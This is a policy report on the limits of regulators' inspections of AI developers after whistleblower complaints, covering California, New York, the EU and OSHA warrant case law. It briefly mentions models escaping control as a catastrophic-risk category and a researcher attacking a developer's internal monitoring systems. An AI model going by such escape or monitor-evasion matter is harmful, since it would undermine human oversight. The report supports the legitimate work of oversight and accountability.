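# Scope limits on regulators' access to AI developers' facilities, compute and records

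## What regulators inspect at an AI developer, and what limits the scope

The scope of an inspection is how much of an organisation officials may examine, and on what terms. A factory inspector who hears about one unguarded saw might check only that saw or the whole plant. AI regulators now face a similar choice when an employee reports that a company training large AI models broke a safety rule. They must decide whether to request one test record or examine all of the company's models, data centres and safety decisions.

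The rules such an employee might invoke are recent. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, according to a guide updated in July 2026 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' systems. The American state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, meaning written rules for testing models, judging their risks and deciding whether to continue or release. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

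That last provision gave employees' complaints more legal weight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before SB 53 became law, noted that a company could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model and perhaps break no existing law.

The law is much less settled on how far an inspector may go after such a complaint. Most of it comes from American workplace safety and from European competition inspections. Those rules bind AI developers as they bind any employer or competitor, but their drafters did not have AI models in mind, so they serve only as precedents for overseeing AI.

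### What there is to inspect

An AI developer's business centres on a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A training run is one continuous process of fitting those numbers on a computing cluster, a large group of linked chips. During the run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. "Compute" means both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The American state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's safety duties generally start at 10^25 FLOP.

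Besides the files, a developer holds a great deal of ordinary corporate evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of access that an auditor might want. The paper concerns private auditors whom a developer agrees to admit, but a regulator would want much the same things.

| What | What it includes | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
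| Offices and staff | Evaluators, engineers, managers, board members | Who ran a test, who approved it, how the process works in practice |
| Data centres, owned or rented | Chips, networks, physical security | How much compute exists and which jobs occupy it |
| Weights and checkpoints | The current model, earlier versions, variants with few safeguards | What the model can do, and whether the tested version is the one in use |
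| Training code and data | Procedures, settings, summaries of the data | How the developer produced the model |
| Cluster logs | Start and stop times, chips allocated, access records | Whether a run or test took place, and for how long |
| Test results | Prompts, scoring rules, model outputs | Whether the test matches the developer's description of it |
| Safety decisions | Risk assessments, minutes, approvals | Who judged the risk acceptable, and on what evidence |
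| Internal messages | Emails, request tickets, escalation threads | What people knew when they approved |

A developer rarely has just one model in one place. Brundage and colleagues describe portfolios that include checkpoints, research models, preview builds for partners, versions for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Some weights may be stored in a customer's data centre. If the developer rents a cluster, the cluster's owner may hold records that the developer does not, and may have nothing to do with the suspected violation.

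Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that auditors of the largest data centres receive regular usage reports and that regulators eventually visit to check whether anyone has tampered with the chips. One technique he describes is to send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation, so these checks can be very broad without exposing many secrets.

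### Four questions inside one word

When a company and a regulator argue about the "scope" of an inspection, they may disagree about what triggers it, which places and records it covers (breadth), how closely inspectors may look (depth), or how inspectors may use what they find.

The *Field Operations Manual* of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety agency, distinguishes complaint inspections from programmed inspections by what triggers them. Officials open a complaint inspection because someone, often an employee, reported a suspected violation. They select targets for programmed inspections under a general plan with neutral criteria. For construction, for instance, OSHA's national office sends local offices a randomly selected list of building projects, so no inspector has singled out a particular builder. Not every complaint leads to an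 inspection, and OSHA ranks complaints and referrals third in priority, behind imminent dangers and behind deaths and catastrophes, but ahead of programmed visits.

What prompts an inspection does not determine how much it covers. An older OSHA manual divided both programmed and unprogrammed inspections into two classes by breadth, and called the wider class "comprehensive". Such inspections are also called "full-scope" or "wall-to-wall". This report uses "company-wide inspection" to mean an inspection of the whole workplace or organisation, whatever prompted it. Even a comprehensive inspection, in OSHA's sense, was a substantially complete inspection only of the areas of high potential hazard, and inspectors had some discretion over what to leave out.

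If an employer refuses entry, an American inspector will often need an administrative warrant, which is a judge's permission for a regulatory inspection and requires a weaker justification than a criminal search warrant. The warrant, or in other legal systems a decision or written request, names the suspected violation that the inspection concerns, called the stated subject. Expansion means widening the inspection beyond that subject after it has begun. American courts have disagreed over whether a complaint about one hazard can justify a search of the whole workplace.

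Limits on the breadth of an inspection at an AI developer have to refer to models, training runs, teams and dates as well as addresses. Floor space largely determines breadth at a factory, but it is a poor measure at a developer, where copies of one model's weights may sit in several buildings and a single room of evaluators may assess every model the company makes. An order that confined inspectors to that room could still give them access to the safety record of the entire business.

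Model access levels describe how deeply an inspector can examine a model. With black-box access, an inspector can send the model questions and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the scores the model assigns to possible outputs or a record of its intermediate reasoning. White-box access covers the weights and the internal activations, which are the values the model computes as it works. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows requests for access as deep as source code and weights, provided the access suits the objectives of the evaluation.

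Access to records also varies in depth. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send officials quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of models. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a summary leaves out the evaluation data behind it, and that neither law provides an independent way to check its accuracy.

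The remaining limits concern how inspectors may use what they find. An inspector who opens a cluster log to check one test may come across a security breach that nobody complained about. She then needs to know whether she can act on it, copy the log or pass the log to another agency. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to settle such points in advance, including how auditors may use and store information and when their access may expand or end. For a regulator, much of this has to be set by statute. Illinois's law, for example, will let a developer require its yearly private auditor to read sensitive material on the premises and to respect limits on copying. Such arrangements, called managed access, let an inspector verify a point while shielding secrets that do not bear on it.

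These settings can vary independently. An inspector might have white-box access to one model and see nothing else, or might query every model the company has without access to the weights. Different objections therefore call for different limits. If a developer fears the theft of its weights, it is objecting to depth and use, and confining the inspection to fewer models would only partly address that. A strict confidentiality rule would do little for a developer that is worried about breadth because it fears an open-ended search for violations.

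### Why employees matter as a source

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a publicly available model because users report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals study it. Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model only within its own organisation, gives outsiders none of these sources of information. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, how capable they are or what staff do with them.

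This matters because internal models are significant tools that often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. Developers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and an internal model may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points to growing evidence that companies use systems internally, sometimes for a long time, before releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development.

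*AI Behind Closed Doors* also claimed that no governance of internal deployment existed. SB 53 has made that claim partly outdated. Besides the quarterly summaries, it requires a large developer's framework to provide for a review of risk assessments before the company uses a frontier model "extensively" internally. Neither the California nor the New York law defines "extensively", so it is hard to say when experimental use starts to require the review.

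A power to demand documents is not enough by itself, because officials have to know what to ask for and whom to ask. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and weights on request, but a company could run a powerful system internally for years without the department learning that it existed. New York's registration rule helps identify developers but does not list their internal systems. Regulators receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong.

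Kwon and Casper conclude that insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. This may be slightly overstated, since outsiders can also find faults when they are given access. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But such access depends on the developer's cooperation, and a developer with something to hide has little reason to cooperate.

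When regulators rely on employees to report violations, an employee has to notice the problem, realise that it matters legally and accept a risk to their career. Even then, they can report only what they have seen. A complaint may be narrow because the violation is narrow or because the complainant works in one part of the company, and the regulator usually cannot tell which from the complaint alone. This is probably the best reason to let inspectors look beyond what the complaint alleges, but it is a weak reason to let them inspect everything, since one person's account of one event is little evidence of events that person never saw.

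### An invented case: the test that stopped early

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer tells a regulator that a colleague stopped a dangerous-capability test of one model early, and that a manager then signed the test off as complete. Such a test might measure whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer's safety framework requires the full test. The developer has six models, all served by one evaluation team, and two clusters, one of which it rents.

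Nobody involved necessarily intended to deceive. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can stay on schedule. The report is as consistent with a tired manager who thought the remaining questions would change nothing as it is with deliberate fraud, because both look like a completed test from outside the company.

The scope of the inspection depends on how the regulator reads this complaint. If the complaint is only about the test, the narrowest reading, the regulator would ask for the test plan, the outputs, the log of when the job started and stopped, and the sign-off. If it is about the model, the regulator would also ask for the model's other tests, its checkpoints and any version already in use inside the company. If it is about the team, the inspector would also want the approvals for five other models,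 whose tests the same people signed off under the same deadlines. If it is about the company, whose managers set the deadlines and whose framework let a false sign-off through, the scope would include both clusters and all the safety records.

The evaluator's words fit all four readings. Brundage and colleagues give a reason for a broader inspection, which they call "portfolio blindness". An audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead because it left out a riskier one. An inspector who confirmed that this one test fell short, and had the developer run it again, would learn nothing about the other five models. But the evaluator has made no accusation about those five. Each wider reading exposes more secrets on less evidence, and if the inspection reaches the rented cluster, it also affects the cluster's owner, who may have done nothing wrong.

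A broader scope also costs more. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a private audit of a single system lasting some weeks or a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a longer audit that also covers the company's wider practices would cost $1 million or more. A regulator's costs would differ, but it also has a limited number of people who can read a cluster log, and they can't inspect another developer while they work through six models at one.

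## How an employee's complaint reaches a regulator

The evaluator who saw a test stop early can send her complaint to several authorities. Most AI whistleblower laws govern whether her employer may then fire her, sue her or hold her to a secrecy agreement. They contain much less about what an authority must do with her information, and the American ones contain nothing about inspection. Under workplace safety law, by contrast, a signed complaint that meets the legal test can oblige OSHA to inspect.

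The table covers only what each complaint brings about by itself. An authority may hold wider powers under other laws.

| Route | Who can use it | What the authority must do | Power of entry from the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to California's Attorney General | Certain safety staff for catastrophic risks; any employee for a violation of law | Refer hotline calls for possible investigation; publish yearly totals | None |
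| Public report to California's Office of Emergency Services | Anyone | Nothing: the office may review the report | None |
| New York Attorney General's portal | Anyone with information | The September 2026 appeal created no duty | None |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees, contractors | Nothing about the reported danger | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Take the complaint into account | None, though the authority may have such powers already |
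| EU AI Act, Article 89(2) | Companies that build on a developer's model | No stated duty to investigate | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | Nothing: the Commission may use its powers | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | National authorities must acknowledge, follow up and reply | None |

### California

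California's SB 53, as enacted, forbids developers above the 10^26 FLOP threshold from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

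Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, finds this definition unclear. It might include everyone who works on information security, because theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, or it might include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most staff whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

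The evaluator may not need to settle this. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reasonably believes, even without proof, that the employer broke a law and reports it to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority to act. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, so she can report the unfinished test without alleging that anyone might die. If she were a contractor, neither law would clearly protect her. LawAI considers this a serious gap because developers often use contractors to test models.

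An employee's evidence may include trade secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law seems not to have that immunity, even where SB 53 protects her from retaliation.

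SB 53 lists the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company as recipients of employees' complaints. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. The Office of Emergency Services, which collects developers' own incident reports, is not a listed recipient. The California Legislature's (2025) bill analysis describes a separate mechanism through which members of the public, including contractors, can report critical safety incidents to that office. But the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, and most of the incidents that qualify have already caused harm.

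SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate an employee's report. Covered employees may use an existing state hotline, and the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate authority "for review and possible investigation", according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee summary of the law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed. LawAI sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to step in where nobody has broken a law. The state therefore has the weakest basis for an inspection when a report concerns a danger that violates no law, which is the kind of report that SB 53 newly protects.

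In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) objected that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The bill's history partly bears this out. The draft described in LawAI's earlier guide covered contractors as well as employees, and did not limit reports of danger to staff with particular safety duties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also recorded an amendment that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. But other changes broadened what can be reported. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people in the draft to 50 in the final version. The only violation the draft singled out was a false or misleading statement about risk, whereas the enacted law protects reports of any violation of SB 53.

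### New York

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked people with inside knowledge of AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report, they can report anonymously, and the appeal named no company or investigation.

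The office has had a whistleblower portal for years, although some coverage, including Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*, described the portal as newly opened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019) described a platform that required Tor, software that hides a user's location, and gave each complainant a code for later messages. The main change in 2026 was probably that the office invited AI workers to submit complaints.

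Such an appeal cannot give officials new powers or oblige them to act on a tip. The office could demand records only under its existing authority, and only in connection with a law that the company may have broken. For the unfinished test, it could be hard to identify such a law before New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Until then, the office can enforce the state's data-security law, the SHIELD Act, and bring civil cases over fraud, privacy and hacking. A false public statement about the test might fall into one of those categories, but an undisclosed breach of an internal procedure might not.

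New York protects people who report more broadly than California does. LawAI notes that New York's protection covers contractors and reports of significant danger to even one person. A complaint may also help preserve evidence, because a developer that reasonably expects an investigation may have to keep relevant documents, according to a summary for companies on Mondaq.

James has since set up a unit to handle such cases. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit, announced on 17 November, will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to other investigations. The office was still hiring lawyers for it later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

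### The federal bill

No federal statute specifically protects people who report AI safety risks from private companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a supervisor with authority to act.

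The bill has no casualty threshold, so it is wider than SB 53 in that respect. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point to two gaps that would affect the evaluator. The bill covers only violations of federal law, so it would not protect her for reporting that her employer broke SB 53. She could rely on the danger provision instead, but because it refers to a "failure to appropriately respond", the company could argue that it had responded. The analysis comes from groups that campaign for the bill, so their criticism of its wording is more persuasive than their praise.

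Secrecy agreements are another weak point. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts his case and objects that the federal proposals would make such agreements unenforceable against someone who has already spoken but would not punish a company for imposing them. SB 53 is stricter because it forbids a developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report.

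The bill would not give federal officials the power to inspect AI developers. Its remedies, such as reinstatement and double back pay, address retaliation. LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so an official who received a credible warning might have no legal means of checking it.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that skips a recorded vote and fails if a single senator objects. He did not succeed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November. The protections could also pass as part of the yearly defence bill, to which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed a nearly identical amendment in June. Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to that bill in November,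 chiefly on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has several complaint routes, and the most formal of them do not suit an employee of a model developer. Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, usually a national body that polices products. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require it to open an investigation. The EU's general market surveillance regulation can give these authorities powers to enter business premises, whether or not anyone has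 complained. But national authorities mainly supervise AI systems, and model developers answer to the AI Office.

Article 89(2) covers complaints about those developers, but the right to make them belongs to "downstream providers", meaning companies that build someone else's model into their own systems. The company must identify a contact point at the developer, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why it believes the developer infringed them. A complaint does not guarantee an investigation, because Article 89 lets the AI Office decide whether to take the steps it needs to monitor compliance.

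The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also issue a warning under Article 90. It may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The Commission may then request information or evaluate the model, but it is not required to investigate, and the alert gives it no right to enter a building.

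The evaluator's natural route is the AI Office's whistleblower channel, which opened in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Legal protection came later, on 2 August 2026, when Article 87 took effect and applied the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of AI Act infringements.

The directive protects a wide group, including contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. It also places duties on whoever receives a report, which the American laws mostly do not. National authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. They must therefore assess the allegation, but they can close the file without an inspection. These duties bind national authorities through each member state's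 law and do not directly bind the AI Office.

Many employees of AI developers work in California, where an EU member state's employment law probably cannot stop a dismissal. The list of recipients to whom SB 53 protects disclosures does not include foreign regulators. An evaluator in San Francisco may therefore have the least certain protection when contacting the AI Office, even though it may be the authority with the clearest responsibility for the model.

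### How scope can expose the complainant

Suppose three people knew the test had stopped early. If inspectors ask only for that test's log and sign-off, the manager who signed it can guess that one of the three complained. If they ask for the logs of every dangerous-capability test on all six models over the past year, the request could stem from a complaint by anyone on the evaluation team, a tip from outside or a routine check. LawAI describes the same problem in internal reporting channels, where a company can more easily work out who used a channel when fewer people are allowed to use it.

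A broad inspection only partly hides who complained. A manager who already knows what went wrong may suspect the same few people whatever the inspectors request. Inspectors can also reveal the complainant by asking for a document by its exact file name, or by interviewing only the people who ran the test. The law may also require inspectors to state the subject of the inspection. A more precise description better protects the company from an open-ended search, but it may reveal more about the complainant.

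Inspectors could ease this conflict by first asking only for the start times, stop times and approvals of every test, which would expose few secrets. They could then look closely at any tests that appear irregular. The unfinished test would stand out in the company's own records, giving the inspectors a reason for closer questions that did not depend on the complaint. But the need to hide a source would be a poor reason to take the weights of five other models, because it is not evidence that anything is wrong with them.

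The Whistleblower Directive's confidentiality rule covers the complainant's name and any information from which someone could deduce it, directly or indirectly. That arguably includes the wording of a request for records. The rule has an exception where the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case, for instance to protect the accused company's right to defend itself, but authorities must normally warn the complainant first.

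California's protection is weaker. The Senate committee's summary describes a duty to keep a hotline caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review, so LawAI's criticism that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirement seems too strong for the hotline. But an inspection would normally come after that review, when the choice of records to inspect could start to identify the caller.

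The best-practice guide *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that authorities keep both the report and the complainant's identity confidential, and that they offer a way to report anonymously. It also recommends that the agencies receiving reports have AI expertise. This expertise helps protect anonymity, because an official who cannot read a cluster log may have to ask the company to explain it, revealing which log is of interest. Two-way anonymous contact also helps, because officials can ask the complainant what a record means before they approach the employer.

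Ganz and Koch would extend protection to people whose employer believes they are whistleblowers, even if they are not. In the example, the manager has three suspects and may punish the wrong one. If the law protects only the person who complained, a colleague punished by mistake could have no legal claim. Ganz and Koch also favour a presumption that any dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, though an inspection that begins months later could easily fall outside that period.

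Employees who never complained may still have to answer inspectors' questions. The guide recommends protecting anyone who testifies or assists in a lawful investigation, and anyone who refuses an order to break the law. The federal bill would cover testimony and assistance but not refusal. In California, section 1102.5 protects employees who give information about a suspected violation to a public body conducting an investigation. But LawAI warns that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluation firms that take part in an investigation. Inspectors may need to ask the firm that ran a test whether it was complete, and the developer could respond by ending the firm's access to its models.

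## How American courts limit inspections that begin with a complaint

The AI whistleblower laws do not specify how far an inspector may go after a complaint. American courts have argued over that question in workplace safety cases since the late 1970s, and their rulings are the most developed American precedent for AI inspections. Workplace safety inspectors can enter a developer's data centre after a report of exposed wiring, but they have no authority over the safety of AI models, so they could not investigate a report that a dangerous-capability test ended early.

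Many of these cases apply the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. It protects businesses as well as homes, and it binds state and federal officials whatever they regulate. So if an AI inspector wanted to enter a developer's offices without consent, a judge would probably start from these rulings.

### What a complaint must contain and what a warrant requires

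Section 8(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets OSHA inspectors enter any workplace at reasonable times and examine all pertinent conditions, machines and materials. The Labor Department's lawyers, Nanda, Baird and colleagues (2021), write in *Brief of Appellee Martin J. Walsh, United States Secretary of Labor* that section 8(f)(1) requires OSHA to carry out a "special inspection" as soon as practicable if a written employee complaint gives it reason to believe that a violation exists.

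*Trinity Industries, Inc* (1992) sets out the requirements for a formal complaint to OSHA. It is a decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations. The complaint must be in writing and signed by at least one employee or employee representative. It must allege an imminent danger or a violation that threatens physical harm, and state the grounds with reasonable particularity. OSHA then decides whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the allegation. An anonymous message of the kind New York's portal accepts would not meet this test, although OSHA may still act on an informal complaint.

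Neither section mentions a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that OSHA needs one if the employer refuses entry. The Court said OSHA could justify a warrant with either specific evidence of an existing violation, which can come from an employee's complaint, or a neutral plan of the kind used for programmed inspections. Such a plan might rely on how workers are distributed across industries and the desired frequency of inspections.

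OSHA can usually inspect the whole workplace under a neutral plan, but specific evidence against a company generally supports only a narrower inspection. Courts allow the broader inspection even without such evidence because a neutral plan protects a company from being singled out. When officials pick a company because of an accusation, only the accusation justifies their presence, so it also limits what they may examine.

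### The split between the appeals courts

Each federal court of appeals covers a region called a circuit, and its rulings bind only the lower federal courts in that region. In *Marshall v. North American Car* (1980), the Third Circuit held that the scope of a complaint inspection must bear an appropriate relationship to the alleged violation. It based this limit on the wording of section 8(f).

The Eleventh Circuit set a similar limit in *Donovan v. Sarasota Concrete* (1982), but based it on the danger of abuse. As Judge Steele summarised the reasoning in *USA v. Mar-Jac Poultry, Inc* (2018), when an inspection begins with a complaint, no neutral guidelines ensure that officials did not choose the target to harass it, so a judge must look more closely at the individual case. If OSHA has only a complaint about a localised condition, it may search only to find out whether that complaint is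 valid. The court said a full inspection might be justified if the company also had a pattern of past violations, or if the alleged violation permeated the workplace.

The difference in reasoning matters outside workplace safety. An AI statute need not copy section 8(f), so the Third Circuit's reading of that section might not be relevant to it. But the concern about abuse would apply to any statute that let officials enter a company because of an accusation.

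The Seventh Circuit, by contrast, allowed a full inspection in *Burkart Randall v. Marshall* (1980). Employees had complained of toilets in poor repair, unsanitary eating conditions and inadequate fire escapes, mostly around one department. Judge Sprecher wrote that an inspection based on complaints need not be limited to their subject matter unless extraordinary circumstances made a broader one unreasonable. But the three judges did not agree on that principle. Judge Wood dissented because OSHA had given the magistrate, the junior federal judge who issued the warrant, no information about the plant's layout. Judge Fairchild found much of the dissent persuasive and voted for the full inspection only because the hazards seemed "sufficiently diffuse".

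The Ninth Circuit nonetheless adopted the broad rule. Judge Choy (1982), in *Raymond J. Donovan, Secretary of Labor v. Burlington Northern Inc*, described both positions and sided with *Burkart Randall*, noting that OSHA's regulations were consistent with it. An employee at a freight-car repair yard in Montana had complained of hazards that included ventilation defects, and a company memorandum posted at the site supported part of the complaint. A district judge cancelled the inspection warrant because it covered more than the complaint did. The Ninth Circuit reversed him, holding that the magistrate could reasonably have believed that finding ventilation hazards required inspecting the entire premises.

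Burlington Northern objected that the yard was too large and varied for that. Choy replied that courts assess a warrant on what the magistrate knew when issuing it, but the company had given this information to the district judge. This rule is difficult for employers because OSHA normally applies for a warrant without telling them, so they have no chance to describe the site beforehand.

In *Donovan v. Fall River Foundry Co., Inc*, Judge Pell (1983) of the Seventh Circuit drew the opposite conclusion from the employer's absence, reasoning that if only OSHA appears before the magistrate, it must explain why a broad inspection is appropriate. He denied that *Burkart Randall* had made every complaint a sufficient reason to inspect a whole plant.

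*Fall River* shows how a court can test the connection. Workers at the foundry had complained about gases, dust, fumes and noise in a few departments. Those departments occupied 10,522 of the building's more than 60,000 square feet. They were behind floor-to-ceiling concrete walls and had separate ventilation, heating, electricity and water. Pell reasoned that the conditions could exist elsewhere only if they spread through the building or recurred around similar machines. The walls made spreading unlikely, and nothing before the magistrate suggested that the conditions recurred around similar machines. OSHA pointed to its inspector's sworn statement that employees faced dust "throughout the shop", but the agency's complaint form mentioned dust in only one department.

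Pell was even stricter about documents. The warrant covered any records, files or papers bearing on whether the workplace was free from recognised hazards, and OSHA apparently thought this let inspectors enter the administrative offices. The Ninth Circuit had accepted identical language in two cases, but Pell thought the wording could let inspectors examine every company document to decide which ones were relevant, and that very few reported violations would ever justify that. He upheld the warrant only after narrowing it to the complaint area and the records that the law required the foundry to show OSHA, which were all that inspectors had looked at.

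The circuits therefore differ less on the facts than in their stated rules. Complaints about sanitation, fire escapes and ventilation, which are found throughout a factory, led the Seventh and Ninth Circuits to approve full inspections. The courts still disagree about who loses when the magistrate knows nothing about the layout. Under *Burlington Northern* the employer probably loses, and under *Fall River* OSHA does.

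The Ninth Circuit's view may be especially relevant to AI because that circuit includes California. But its rule rests on *Burkart Randall*, a Seventh Circuit decision that the same court later read narrowly in *Fall River*. Also, if a state official sought a warrant from a California state court, the judges could treat federal appeals rulings as persuasive but would not have to follow them.

### Trinity Industries: from one complaint to a full inspection

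On 23 February 1988, an employee of Trinity Industries, which made tanks and pressure vessels in Sharonville, Ohio, filed a formal complaint about one production area. According to OSHRC, the employee reported that grinders and rollers running at 440 volts had cords rated for 208, that gas cylinders were unsecured, and that materials blocked aisles where the floors were slick with oil. Trinity turned inspectors away the next day, and OSHA obtained a warrant the day after that.

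The warrant let OSHA inspect the hazards in the complaint and review the site's injury and illness records. It also let OSHA inspect the entire site if the records showed a lost-workday injury rate of at least 4.2, the national average for manufacturing. This rate measures how often injuries cause employees to lose working days.

The conditional part came from an OSHA instruction, CPL 2.45A. Under this plan, a complaint led to a full inspection if OSHA had reasonable grounds to believe the complaint, the industry had a high injury rate, the site had not had a complete safety inspection in the current or previous two fiscal years, and the site's own injury rate was at or above the national average. OSHA said it had established all of these conditions except the one about the site's own injury rate.

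Trinity challenged the warrant. The magistrate let OSHA inspect the hazards in the complaint but put the records review and the full inspection on hold. Inspectors made the limited visit in August 1988 and issued citations. In April 1989, the Sixth Circuit refused Trinity's request for further delay, and the company agreed to open its records. OSHA calculated a rate of 13.6, more than three times the threshold, and in May it sent one team to inspect the whole site for safety hazards and another for health hazards. After these inspections, OSHA issued five more citations, with proposed penalties of almost $33,000.

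Trinity then argued that OSHA should not be able to use the evidence from the full inspection. The Review Commission rejected this argument in 1992. It reasoned that OSHA could not file complaints itself, so a plan that depended on complaints gave officials no opportunity to single out a company.

In the Sixth Circuit, Judge Martin (1994) disagreed in *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*. He reasoned that the other conditions might be objective, but OSHA would never have applied them to Trinity without the complaint, so it had not selected the company neutrally. A single warrant obtained because of a complaint therefore could not authorise a full inspection under this plan. Judge Batchelder argued in a concurrence that a search is just as arbitrary when a vindictive employee prompts it as when an official does. She added that OSHA also had some discretion,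 since it decided which complaints were reasonable.

Martin did not object to OSHA reviewing all of Trinity's injury records. The law already required employers to keep them for OSHA, and the entries related to the complaint would have been hard to separate from the rest. The Third Circuit had likewise allowed OSHA to subpoena such records in *Dole v. Trinity Industries* (1990). Under Martin's procedure for later cases, OSHA would obtain a warrant limited to the complaint, carry out that inspection and review the records. If the results made it suspect wider problems, it would apply for a second warrant based on them.

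He allowed for exceptions where the site was already due for a full programmed inspection or the alleged hazard affected the entire workplace. He also distinguished between safety and health hazards. Evidence that justified a full inspection for safety hazards, such as unguarded machines, did not automatically justify one for health hazards.

Trinity still lost the case. The Sixth Circuit held that OSHA could not use unlawfully obtained evidence to penalize past violations unless its officials had relied on the warrant in good faith. The court found that they had, because their application was accurate and several judges had let the warrant stand. Even without good faith, OSHA could use such evidence to order an employer to correct a danger. If courts took the same approach to AI, evidence that could not support a fine might still allow a regulator to order a developer to repeat a test.

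### Expansion after the inspection begins

*Trinity* requires new findings before OSHA can widen its inspection, but Martin did not explain how strong they must be. *Mar-Jac* suggests that a list of injuries may not be enough. That case began with an employer's accident report, but the Eleventh Circuit applied the limit from *Sarasota Concrete* because OSHA was again acting on information about one workplace.

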